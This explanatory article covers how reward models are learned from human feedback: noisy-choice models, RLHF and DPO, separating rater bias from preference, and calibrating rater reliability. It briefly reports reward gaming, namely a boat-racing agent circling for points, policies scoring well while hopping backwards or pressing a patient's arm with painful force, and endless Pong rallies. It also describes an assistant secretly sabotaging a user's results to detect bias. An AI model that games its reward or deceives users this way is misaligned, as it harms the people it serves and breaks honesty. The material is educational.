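# Correcting for individual bias and combining feedback types in reward learning

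## How a system learns a reward from human feedback

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their feedback. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In the textbook setting, a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that scores states, actions or answers by how much a person wants them. In reward learning, the system instead estimates this function from feedback, and the estimate is called a reward model. People give the feedback by demonstrating a task, choosing between two attempts, or grading attempts, correcting them or stopping them early. Versions of this method are used for robots, simulated control tasks and language models.

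Human feedback always contains errors. Noise has no consistent direction and averages out over many judgements, while bias leans the same way every time and does not average out. People also differ in which types of feedback they give well. One person may be good at comparing options but bad at demonstrating a task, and another may be the reverse. A system that could model each person's errors could correct their feedback before it shaped the reward. Whether it can do this depends first on how it interprets feedback.

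### Why not write the reward down?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer intended.

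The best-known case is an agent trained on a boat-racing game, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

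Someone else designed the points in that game, but experts also do badly with rewards they write themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent should stay fed for as long as possible and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy did not match the task. They tended to score each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. If the agent gets a bonus at every step when it is not thirsty, it can earn more by collecting that bonus than by going to eat.

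Language models now do much of this trial and error, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the reward code they write is typically far better than what humans write. The search still needs a score to optimize, and a policy can still score well while behaving in ways people don't want. On a benchmark of simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards earned about as much. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people did the rating, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their judgment.

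In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) concluded from failures of this kind that a written reward is only an observation about what its designer wants, made with certain situations in mind. Like any other feedback, it is evidence that needs to be interpreted.

### A robot, a rug and six kinds of feedback

The running example is a grid world adapted from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), with numbers added. The grid is three squares high and five wide. A robot starts at the left end of the middle row, the goal is at the right end, and a rug covers the centre square. The robot has six time steps, and at each one it moves one square or stays put. Its position is the state and its move is the action. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a rule for choosing an action in each state is a policy.

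Suppose the rug's owner would give 10 points for reaching the goal, and take off 1 for every move and 3 for every time the robot drives onto the rug. The straight route needs four moves, one of them onto the rug, and is worth 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. The way round needs six moves and is worth 10 − 6 = 4. The robot starts with none of these numbers. The owner can convey them in several forms, or feedback types:

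- A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour, performed by the person. The owner steers the robot round the rug.
- A comparison is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better. The owner watches both routes and picks the way round.
- A rating is a score on a fixed scale. The owner gives the straight route 6 out of 10.
- A correction is an improved version of something the robot did. The robot heads for the rug, and the owner pushes it up a row so that it goes round.
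- A critique marks which parts of a behaviour are good or bad. The owner watches the straight route and marks the step onto the rug as bad and the other steps as fine.
- A stop is an interruption. The robot is rolling back and forth over the rug, and the owner presses the off button.

Each type of feedback leaves part of the reward undetermined. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that demonstrations constrain the reward only along the behaviour shown, and that comparisons don't settle trade-offs beyond the alternatives compared. Ratings rank trajectories but don't record how strongly the person prefers one to another. A stop shows that the behaviour was unacceptable but not what would have been better.

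### A model of a person who makes mistakes

Early work on demonstrations assumed that the person acts optimally. The field quickly moved, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, to a model with room for error, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

This is a Boltzmann distribution, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option. Psychologists and economists use the same model. Jeon and colleagues justify it as the distribution that assumes least (formally, the one with maximum entropy) about a person whose choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward. A wider margin means a smaller β.

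For a comparison there are two options, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B). Their probabilities must sum to 1, so

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

and dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(A) − r(B)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

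The two routes past the rug differ by 1 point. An owner with β = 0.1 picks the better one 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This rises to 73% with β = 1 and 99.995% with β = 10.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two routes' scores, so adding 100 points to both changes nothing. β appears only multiplied by that gap, so an owner with β = 1 and a gap of 2 makes each choice as often as an owner with β = 2 and a gap of 1. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with mild ones.

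The model also predicts that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the options grows, but real raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct choice at 95%. Errors in a consistent direction are a more serious problem, because no positive value of β makes the worse option more likely to be chosen.

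β need not be a guess. It can differ from person to person, and a researcher can measure it with a calibration task, one whose reward is already known. "Calibration" in this sense means fitting a model to a person. The word has a more common meaning in machine learning, that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and that is a different matter.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

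Comparisons fit the noisy-choice model directly because the person is choosing between two things. Jeon and colleagues treated the other types of feedback as choices too, under the name reward-rational choice. Their method specifies which options the person had, stated or implied, and which trajectory each option stands for. Matching options to trajectories is necessary because only trajectories have rewards, and feedback such as a button press has none of its own.

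A demonstrator implicitly chooses among all the trajectories that were possible. Somebody who presses the off button could have left it alone. Pressing it stands for the trajectory up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was going to complete. Writing r for the total reward of a trajectory, the likelihoods (the probability of the observed feedback if a certain reward function were true) are:

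- Demonstration: P(shown | r) = exp(β·r(shown)) / the sum of exp(β·r(ξ)) over every possible trajectory ξ
- Comparison: P(A over B | r) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]
- Stop: P(stop | r) = exp(β·r(halted)) / [exp(β·r(halted)) + exp(β·r(completed))]

In the stop example, the owner presses the button after the robot's first move on the straight route. The halted trajectory is worth −1 and the completed one 3, so with β = 1 the chance of a press is 1.8%. If the penalty for the rug were 9 points instead of 3, completing the route would be worth −3 and the chance would be 88%. A press is therefore strong evidence that this owner's penalty for the rug is far more than 3 points.

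The option sets also explain how much each type of feedback can reveal. When β is very large, every choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward, as Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a person then prefers the route around the rug in a comparison, the penalty for driving over the rug once must be at least as large as the penalty for two extra moves. The comparison gives no information about the goal, since both routes end there. A demonstration of the same route does, because the rejected alternatives include every trajectory that never reaches the goal.

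That extra information creates two problems. Even in this toy grid the robot can string together 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of actions, and in a realistic task nobody can compute the sum in the demonstration formula exactly. The implied set may also be wrong, a risk that Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the owner may never have noticed that there was a way round the rug, in which case driving over it is no sign of indifference to it.

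The likelihoods are modelling decisions, and other researchers make them differently. Ghosal and colleagues model a demonstration action by action, because a person can't choose a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens next. They also assume that the person sees the robot's full plan and chooses when to stop it, so the options are all the possible stopping times rather than just two. For critiques, Jeon and colleagues only sketch a related model, in which the person picks the best segment of a trajectory from all segments of the same length.

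Ratings are the hardest feedback type to fit into this scheme. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, train the reward model to predict the score. Baur and colleagues instead place a series of thresholds along the reward scale, and a trajectory gets a 6 when its value, plus some noise, falls between the fifth and sixth thresholds. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced to account for people who readily give a 7 but almost never give a 10.

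### From one choice to a belief about the reward

Bayes' rule turns a likelihood into a conclusion:

P(r | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | r) × P(r)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of each reward function before the feedback. The left-hand side, the posterior, is its probability after taking the feedback into account.

Suppose the robot's designer assumes that the penalty for crossing the rug is equally likely to be 3 points or zero. With no penalty, the straight route is worth 6 points, 2 more than the way round. The owner picks the way round. With β = 1, that choice has probability 0.73 if the penalty is 3 and 0.12 if it is zero, so the posterior probability that the penalty is 3 is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. A second, independent choice of the same kind raises it to 97%.

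β controls how strongly the system treats a person's choice as evidence of what they want. At a β of 0.1, the same pick moves the posterior only from 50% to 54%. At 10, it moves the posterior to effectively 100%, so if the owner had picked the wrong option by accident, the robot would now assign near-certainty to something false.

### How language models learn from comparisons

When the reward model is a neural network, it is impossible to list every candidate reward and weigh each one, so the usual shortcut is to search for the single reward model that makes the recorded feedback most probable. Christiano and colleagues did this with comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They preferred comparisons to scores because people compared clips more consistently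 than they scored them.

Developers of language models adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt serves as the starting state and the answer as the trajectory. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are good answers to sample instructions. Second, the model produces several answers to each prompt, raters compare them, and developers use the comparison formula to train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. Third, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty if its behaviour moves too far from what it was at the start of this stage.

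Production systems repeat this loop many times, and the 2017 experiments show one reason why. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their reward model for the video game Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

Some developers do not collect new comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains against a reward model that others had already published, so it relies on human judgements that others collected.

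Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. Let π be the language model in training, π₀ the model it started from, x a prompt and y an answer. The last stage of RLHF seeks the π with the highest average reward after subtracting λ times its divergence from π₀. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ, but it is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with anyone's rationality.) The solution has a known form:

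π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ·log Z(x).

The comparison formula depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and the Z(x) terms cancel in that difference. The probability of the rater's choice can then be written entirely in terms of π and π₀. DPO adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the language model also serves as its own reward model.

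*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry formula is still the common model of raters. Its usual form for language models omits β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 for everyone, and has no term for who made the comparison. It therefore gives careful and careless raters the same weight, and a habit that raters share affects the learned reward just as a preference would.

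## Telling a bias from a preference

Suppose the rug's owner gives the robot's straight route 6 out of 10 and a neighbour gives it 9. At least four things could explain the gap:

- Noise: the neighbour judged carelessly and might give it a 7 tomorrow.
- Bias: the neighbour always watches from an angle at which the robot seems to miss the rug.
- Use of the scale: the neighbour thinks no better of the route than the owner does, but gives a 9 to anything acceptable.
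- Different wants: the neighbour doesn't mind wheels on a rug.

More ratings average out noise, a correction removes bias, and rescaling adjusts for a rater's generous use of 9s. If the neighbour wants something different, there is nothing to correct.

Noise is the easiest of the four to measure, because a researcher can ask the same question twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two language-model answers were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in the opposite order. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases, and their scores never changed by more than one point. Two different raters differed by more than one point in about 22% of comparisons. The sample of repeats is small, but it suggests that carelessness explains only part of the disagreement between people.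 According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some raters answer without having any preference. This can also make answers unstable, and averaging those answers can't reveal a preference that doesn't exist.

Raters can use the same scale very differently. When raters in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, their personal averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings still correlated with the group's at 0.71 or higher, so much of the difference lay in how they used the numbers. Comparisons avoid most of this problem, but some of it returns if raters can declare ties. The share of pairs that raters called ties ranged from 0% to 26%.

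A rater's biases are much harder to separate from their preferences, because both persist when a researcher repeats the question or rescales the scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) offers a working rule that treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and variation that leaves the basic order of preference intact as real disagreement. This rule catches slips but can miss bias, because a biased rater can be perfectly consistent.

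### Long answers and missed deadlines

A rater who tends to pick the longer answer may have a bias or a real preference for longer answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "verbosity bias" among the common errors in preference data, because longer answers look more helpful, but it also notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. A little algebra shows why we can't tell from comparisons whether the rater's habit is a bias or a preference.

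Let q be the quality of an answer and ℓ its length in hundreds of words. Suppose the rater really wants length, at w points per hundred words, and that length also misleads the rater as if it were worth another b points. The comparison formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[q(A) − q(B) + (w + b)·(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))])).

The choice probabilities depend only on the sum w + b. A rater with w = 0.5 and b = 0 therefore makes every choice with the same probability as a rater with w = 0 and b = 0.5, and collecting more comparisons does not distinguish them.

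A researcher could bring in outside information, for instance by padding an answer with repetition and counting a preference for the padded version as bias. This works only if the researcher is right that nobody wants the padding, which is an assumption about people's preferences that didn't come from the comparisons.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, but a model that treats human error only as random noise cannot. The missed deadline is consistent both with a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier and with one who overestimated it and wanted to finish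 even later.

Assuming the wrong bias may be no better. If a system decides that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine the system deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

A friend would ask the student how long the paper was supposed to take, assuming that the student answers sincerely and remembers correctly. These are also assumptions about how a person's behaviour relates to what they think and want.

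### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into the person's policy π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees π and wants to know R.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

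Nobody would describe a real person this way, but the behaviour alone doesn't rule it out. The owner who always steers the robot round the rug could be any of these people:

- someone with the wants given earlier who plans well
- someone who wants nothing at all and goes round the rug out of habit
- someone who gets a point for each action they in fact take, and always takes the action that pays at once
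- someone whose wants are the exact opposite of the first person's, and who always picks the worst option available

The last case is the most troubling. The route around the rug earns 4 points, the most that any trajectory can earn in six steps. If every sign in the reward is reversed, the same route earns −4, the lowest possible total, so a person who minimises the reversed reward also chooses it. A robot that adopted the reversed reward and maximised it would stay away from the goal and roll on and off the rug.

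The noisy-choice model has the same symmetry. β multiplies the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Requiring β to be positive is therefore an assumption about the person, though few people would object to it.

Watching the person in enough different environments resolves some other ambiguities in reward learning, but not this one, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

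In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is an average over possible planners:

P(π | R) = the sum over p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

It cannot be calculated until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each way of planning. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, its loss in the worst case is at least half the maximum possible, because the system cannot rule out every reward function that would make the loss that large.

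### Why simpler explanations don't help

Results of this kind are common in learning theory, and the usual solution is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and found that the absurd explanations are simpler by that measure.

An explanation of a person's behaviour consists of a reward function and a planner that turns it into a policy. Running the planner on the reward function takes only a few extra symbols of code, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. A planner that always outputs that policy, paired with a reward of zero, is barely longer than the description and so is close to the minimum. A realistic explanation has to contain more, such as the strength of each bias. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant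 digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic explanations are longer. They do not prove it, partly because anyone who could define "realistic" precisely would have nearly solved the problem. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone who already knew the true explanation could design a language that expresses it in a single symbol.

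The argument about the reversed reward doesn't depend on that informal step. Adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward, turns any explanation into its opposite. So even if the realistic explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be almost as short.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the explanation that the person acts from habit, because that program runs as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the examples above but admit others that divide the behaviour between the two parts.

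In another of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection, have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand, and be letting him win to flatter him. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but her call is sensible under both. Looking inside her head could reveal which is right, because she uses the cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second. But an observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

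People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and a machine needs some too.

### Assumptions that get round the theorem

Shah and colleagues consider three candidates.

Researchers could assume that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the possibilities that the person acts only from habit or minimises reward. But this is a weaker version of the assumption of optimality that they wanted to drop. It is also least accurate when a bias is strong, which is when correction matters most. The further a bias moves behaviour from optimal, the more a system that assumes near-optimal behaviour will mistake the bias for a preference.

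They could instead assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. A student who underestimates the time for one paper probably does so for the next, so they could pool evidence from several tasks. But people use rules of thumb for particular activities, and a bias in one may be absent in another. The assumption is also not enough by itself, because someone who minimises a reversed reward in every task plans just as consistently as someone who maximises the original reward, and behaves the same way.

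Finally, they could calibrate on tasks where they assume the reward is known. If the owner's job in a practice room is to reach a blue square, and the owner reaches it, the owner is not minimising the reward. The assumed reward must match what the owner was trying to do, and it doesn't if the owner also wants to get the exercise over with. This approach must also assume that the bias is stable, because the results carry over to other tasks only if the bias does. Shah and colleagues tried assuming near-optimality and assuming known rewards in simulation, with mixed results.

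### When staged failures reveal a bias

An observer often has no calibration task. An assistant may see which source a user consults but not how useful each source turned out to be. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such an observer can tell a biased user from an unbiased one.

In this model, a user chooses repeatedly among several options, each with a fixed probability of success that the user doesn't know. The user learns by Thompson sampling. At each turn, they draw a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw. A biased user reasons in the same way but misperceives some of the outcomes, and the observer sees only the choices.

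Take a fixed perceptual bias first. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ).

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to the biased user to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. Given the same past experience, an unbiased user whose options really succeed at those perceived rates would hold the same beliefs as the biased user, choose each option with the same probability, and have the same chance of seeing a success next. The two users' choice histories therefore follow the same distribution at any length, and no analysis of the choices can do better than guessing which user is biased. Classifiers trained on 10,000 histories of each kind were right 50% of the time.

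The bias can reverse the user's ranking. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the option that succeeds most often seems to the user to succeed least often, so the user comes to favour the worst option. An observer still cannot detect the bias from the choices alone, because the observer does not know the real success rates. In the simulations, an observer who could see the outcomes did learn which user was biased, which is why calibration tasks are so valuable.

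Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the user always notices a success, but the more confident they are in an option, the less likely they are to register its failures. Such a user can get permanently stuck on an inferior option. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased user after 1,000 choices, relative to always picking the best option.

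The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. Suppose the observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user loses faith and leaves, while a user with strong confirmation bias perceives most of the failures as successes and stays. Biechy and colleagues proved that a finite run of staged failures identifies the bias to any chosen accuracy if the user is confident enough in the option beforehand. In one simulated setting where the observer could force the user's choice, it took 16 rounds for the best test to tell the two kinds of user apart with 95% accuracy, assuming both kinds were equally common. It took 27 rounds when the observer could not force the choice and only made the option fail when the user picked it.

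| | Fixed perceptual bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Observer only watches choices | Cannot identify the bias | Unknown |
| Observer stages failures | No help if the user never mistakes a failure for a success; otherwise it can help, but nobody has shown how much | Identifies the bias if the user is already confident enough |

With a real user, an assistant would have to secretly spoil the results from the user's favourite source 16 times in a row. Biechy and colleagues expect that to cause frustration, loss of trust or abandonment, and they say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that the user has consented to, with counter-evidence the user can check. The gentler procedure still deceives the user, but it reduces the number of staged failures for an unbiased user from about 16 to 10.

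The test can also wrongly classify people as biased. Someone who has relied on a source for ten years may reasonably treat one afternoon of poor results as a temporary fault and keep using the source, but the test would still classify them as biased. The experiments used simulated users and a language model, so it remains unclear how well either description fits real people.

### Which differences are errors?

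Even a developer with a perfect test for bias would still have to decide what to correct. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this decision depends on why the developer consults raters, and distinguishes three roles for them.

- Extension: raters stand in for the system's designers and should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, openly described its method this way. Agreement with the researchers below 75% counted against a candidate rater. In this role, any consistent departure from the designers' view is a bias.
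- Evidence: raters provide information about something independent of the designers. If it is a fact, such as a medication dose, expertise matters and disagreement suggests that someone is wrong. If it is a community's opinion, such as whether a word is offensive, the spread of answers is part of what the developer is trying to measure.
- Authority: raters represent the public and have some right to decide. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

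Whether a rater's taste for long answers is a bias depends on the rater's role. If the task is to pick the answer with the correct dose, being swayed by length is an error. If it is to match a company's house style, the taste leads to errors only when the company wants shorter answers than the rater does. If the task is to find out what users like, the taste is part of what the developer is trying to measure. And if raters have authority over how the system talks, a developer who "corrects" their taste is overruling them. Even raters with that authority can press the wrong button, though, and fixing that slip respects their decision.

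Coyne's distinction also affects quality control. Developers often check raters by how much they agree with each other. This makes sense when raters should converge on a fact or a designer's opinion, but little sense when they are supposed to represent a varied population. A developer who removes dissenters can no longer accurately describe the remaining raters as representative. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that when raters disagree for valid reasons, the method of combining their answers determines which interpretations the system learns about.

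In practice, raters often aren't told which role they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying by whose standard. Coyne recommends splitting feedback into separate questions and choosing a role for each. This seems right, though Coyne acknowledges that it leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict.

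### A separate reward for each person

When people legitimately want different things, a system can learn a separate reward for each person rather than a compromise that may suit nobody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model trained on both users' preferences scores the two answers about equally.

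*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to avoid this, called VPL. One neural network summarises a few of a user's comparisons as a list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores an answer using both the answer and z. Developers train the two networks together on data from many users, so a new user needs to answer only a few questions, between two and eight in the language-model experiments.

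Comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, so the learned rewards were far larger for some values of z than for others. This causes problems when one policy has to serve every user. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, and using it improved the policies.

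VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly in a test with two types of user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, while a single reward model predicted 50%. The test included only pairs on which the users disagreed. VPL still beat the single model when a quarter of the new user's answers were flipped at random. But the users were synthetic and each followed a score for a single quality, so real people with mixed and changing wants may be harder to model.

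VPL can also lose these gains by ignoring z and learning one reward for everybody, as Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On a version of the test with four types of user, this happened at every setting they tried, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a single reward model. To prevent this, they create an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, and train the network so that the average value of z changes sign for the opposite user. Accuracy rose to about 62%.

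None of this separates preferences from biases. Poddar and colleagues say their argument is less about irrationality than about differences between potentially rational preferences. If one user picks long answers because they want detail and another because length misleads them, VPL infers the same z for both and gives both long answers. A bias that all users share doesn't show up as a difference between them, so it ends up in the part of the reward model common to all users. BA-DPO, a method designed to remove raters' bias toward features such as length, also leaves a shared bias undetermined.

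## Measuring how reliable a person is with each type of feedback

Someone who steers a robot badly may still be good at judging which of two routes is better. The noisy-choice model can express this with a separate β for each feedback type, but most early work left β out or used one fixed value for everything. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether measuring β makes a difference, using demonstrations, comparisons and stops from simulated people, then demonstrations and comparisons from seven real people.

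### Fitting β to a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues begin with a calibration phase, in which the system assigns the person a reward to aim for. The only unknown in the choice formula is then β, and the system picks the value that makes the person's responses most probable. For each feedback type, they collected five responses to each of four randomly chosen rewards.

Suppose the 20 responses are comparisons between routes that differ by 1 point, and the rug's owner gets 15 right. The log-likelihood is

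15 × log[1 / (1 + exp(−β))] + 5 × log[1 / (1 + exp(β))].

It is highest when the predicted share of correct choices equals the observed share:

1 / (1 + exp(−β)) = 15/20, so exp(β) = 3 and β = ln 3, or about 1.1.

If the routes had differed by 2 points, the same 15 correct answers would give a β of only 0.55, because a person with a given β makes fewer mistakes when the gap is wider.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of β. A standard approximation gives this owner a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.1, which ranges from near-guessing to choosing correctly almost nine times in ten. If an owner got all 20 right, this method would estimate an infinite β, so in practice the fit needs a cap or a prior.

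The researcher doesn't always need to know the size of each gap. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) sets a similar accuracy factor from a single figure, the share of comparisons between randomly chosen items that match their true order. It assumes that both the items' values and the person's errors follow normal distributions. If d is the standard deviation of the difference in value between two random items, then

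share correct = 1/2 + arctan(β × d)/π.

A person who is right 75% of the time has β = 1/d, and one who is right 90% of the time has a β about three times as large. These values of β are not interchangeable with the ones above, because the errors have a different distribution here. Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings need two figures, the share that are correct and the share that are thumbs-up, because a rater can be generous as well as inaccurate.

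### Why the ratio between two βs matters

Comparisons alone can't separate β from the size of the reward gap. Calibration avoids this problem by supplying a reward in known units. Ghosal and colleagues also scaled all their candidate rewards to the same overall size, so that a given β meant the same thing under each.

With one person and one feedback type, the missing scale often does little harm. Doubling β and halving the reward leaves the order of the options unchanged, so the robot takes the same route. But a system that mixes feedback types must determine which to give more weight to when they disagree.

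Suppose the robot's designer thinks the penalty for crossing the rug is equally likely to be 3 points or zero. In a comparison, the owner picks the way round, which suggests a penalty. But when the owner takes the controls, the robot goes straight over the rug. To keep the sums short, treat the demonstration as a choice between those two routes only. The conclusion then depends on how reliable the owner is with each type:

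| β for comparisons | β for demonstrations | Probability that the penalty is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% |

Multiplying both βs by the same number and dividing the reward by that number would leave these probabilities unchanged. However, rescaling the reward cannot correct an error in the ratio between the two βs.

### Why it is safer to guess low

A system that can't calibrate has to guess β, and the two ways of guessing wrong have different costs.

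Suppose the designer is now choosing between a penalty of 3 points, which is the true penalty, and a penalty of 1. The way round is 1 point better than the straight route if the penalty is 3, and 1 point worse if it is 1. The owner mistakenly picks the straight route. Under the true penalty, the likelihood of that choice is 0.27 if the robot assumes β = 1 and 0.007 if it assumes β = 5. Since the designer thought the two penalties equally likely, these are also the probabilities that the robot now assigns to the true penalty.

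Ghosal and colleagues proved the general version, which is that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × the size of the mistake), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also showed that a higher assumed β makes the robot more confident, whether or not the choice was a mistake. An owner whose real β is 1 makes this mistake 27% of the time, and each time, a robot that assumes β is 5 would become 99.3% sure of the wrong penalty.

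In the reverse case, the owner's real β is 5 but the robot assumes 0.2. A correct choice should raise the probability of the true penalty from 50% to 99.3%, but the robot raises it only to 55%. It needs 25 correct choices to become as confident as it should have been after one. This wastes the owner's time, but the robot's belief still moves toward the true penalty.

A third proposition states that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the system assumes, which would make underestimating β harmless. This is too strong, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. With the denominator restored, a penalty of 9 points makes the owner's choice of the way round more probable than the true penalty of 3 does, at any finite β above zero. A person who never errs does always pick an option that the true reward ranks at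 least joint first, so in a comparison the true reward gives that choice a likelihood of at least one half. One correct answer can therefore at most halve the odds of the true reward against any other, whereas a mistake can reduce them almost to zero. But over many answers the effect adds up. If penalties of 3 and 9 were equally likely beforehand and the robot assumed β = 1, 20 correct choices would leave the true penalty with a probability of only about 0.2%. The robot would still take the right route, because the way round is better under either penalty.

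The simulations fit this account. The robot moved around a grid of 100 squares in four colours and inferred each colour's value from five responses. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot missed by following the reward it had inferred. When the simulated people were very noisy, a robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that fitted β, which did about as well as one told the true value. When people were less noisy than β = 1 implies, regret hardly changed, because the inferred colour values were less accurate but still led to good routes.

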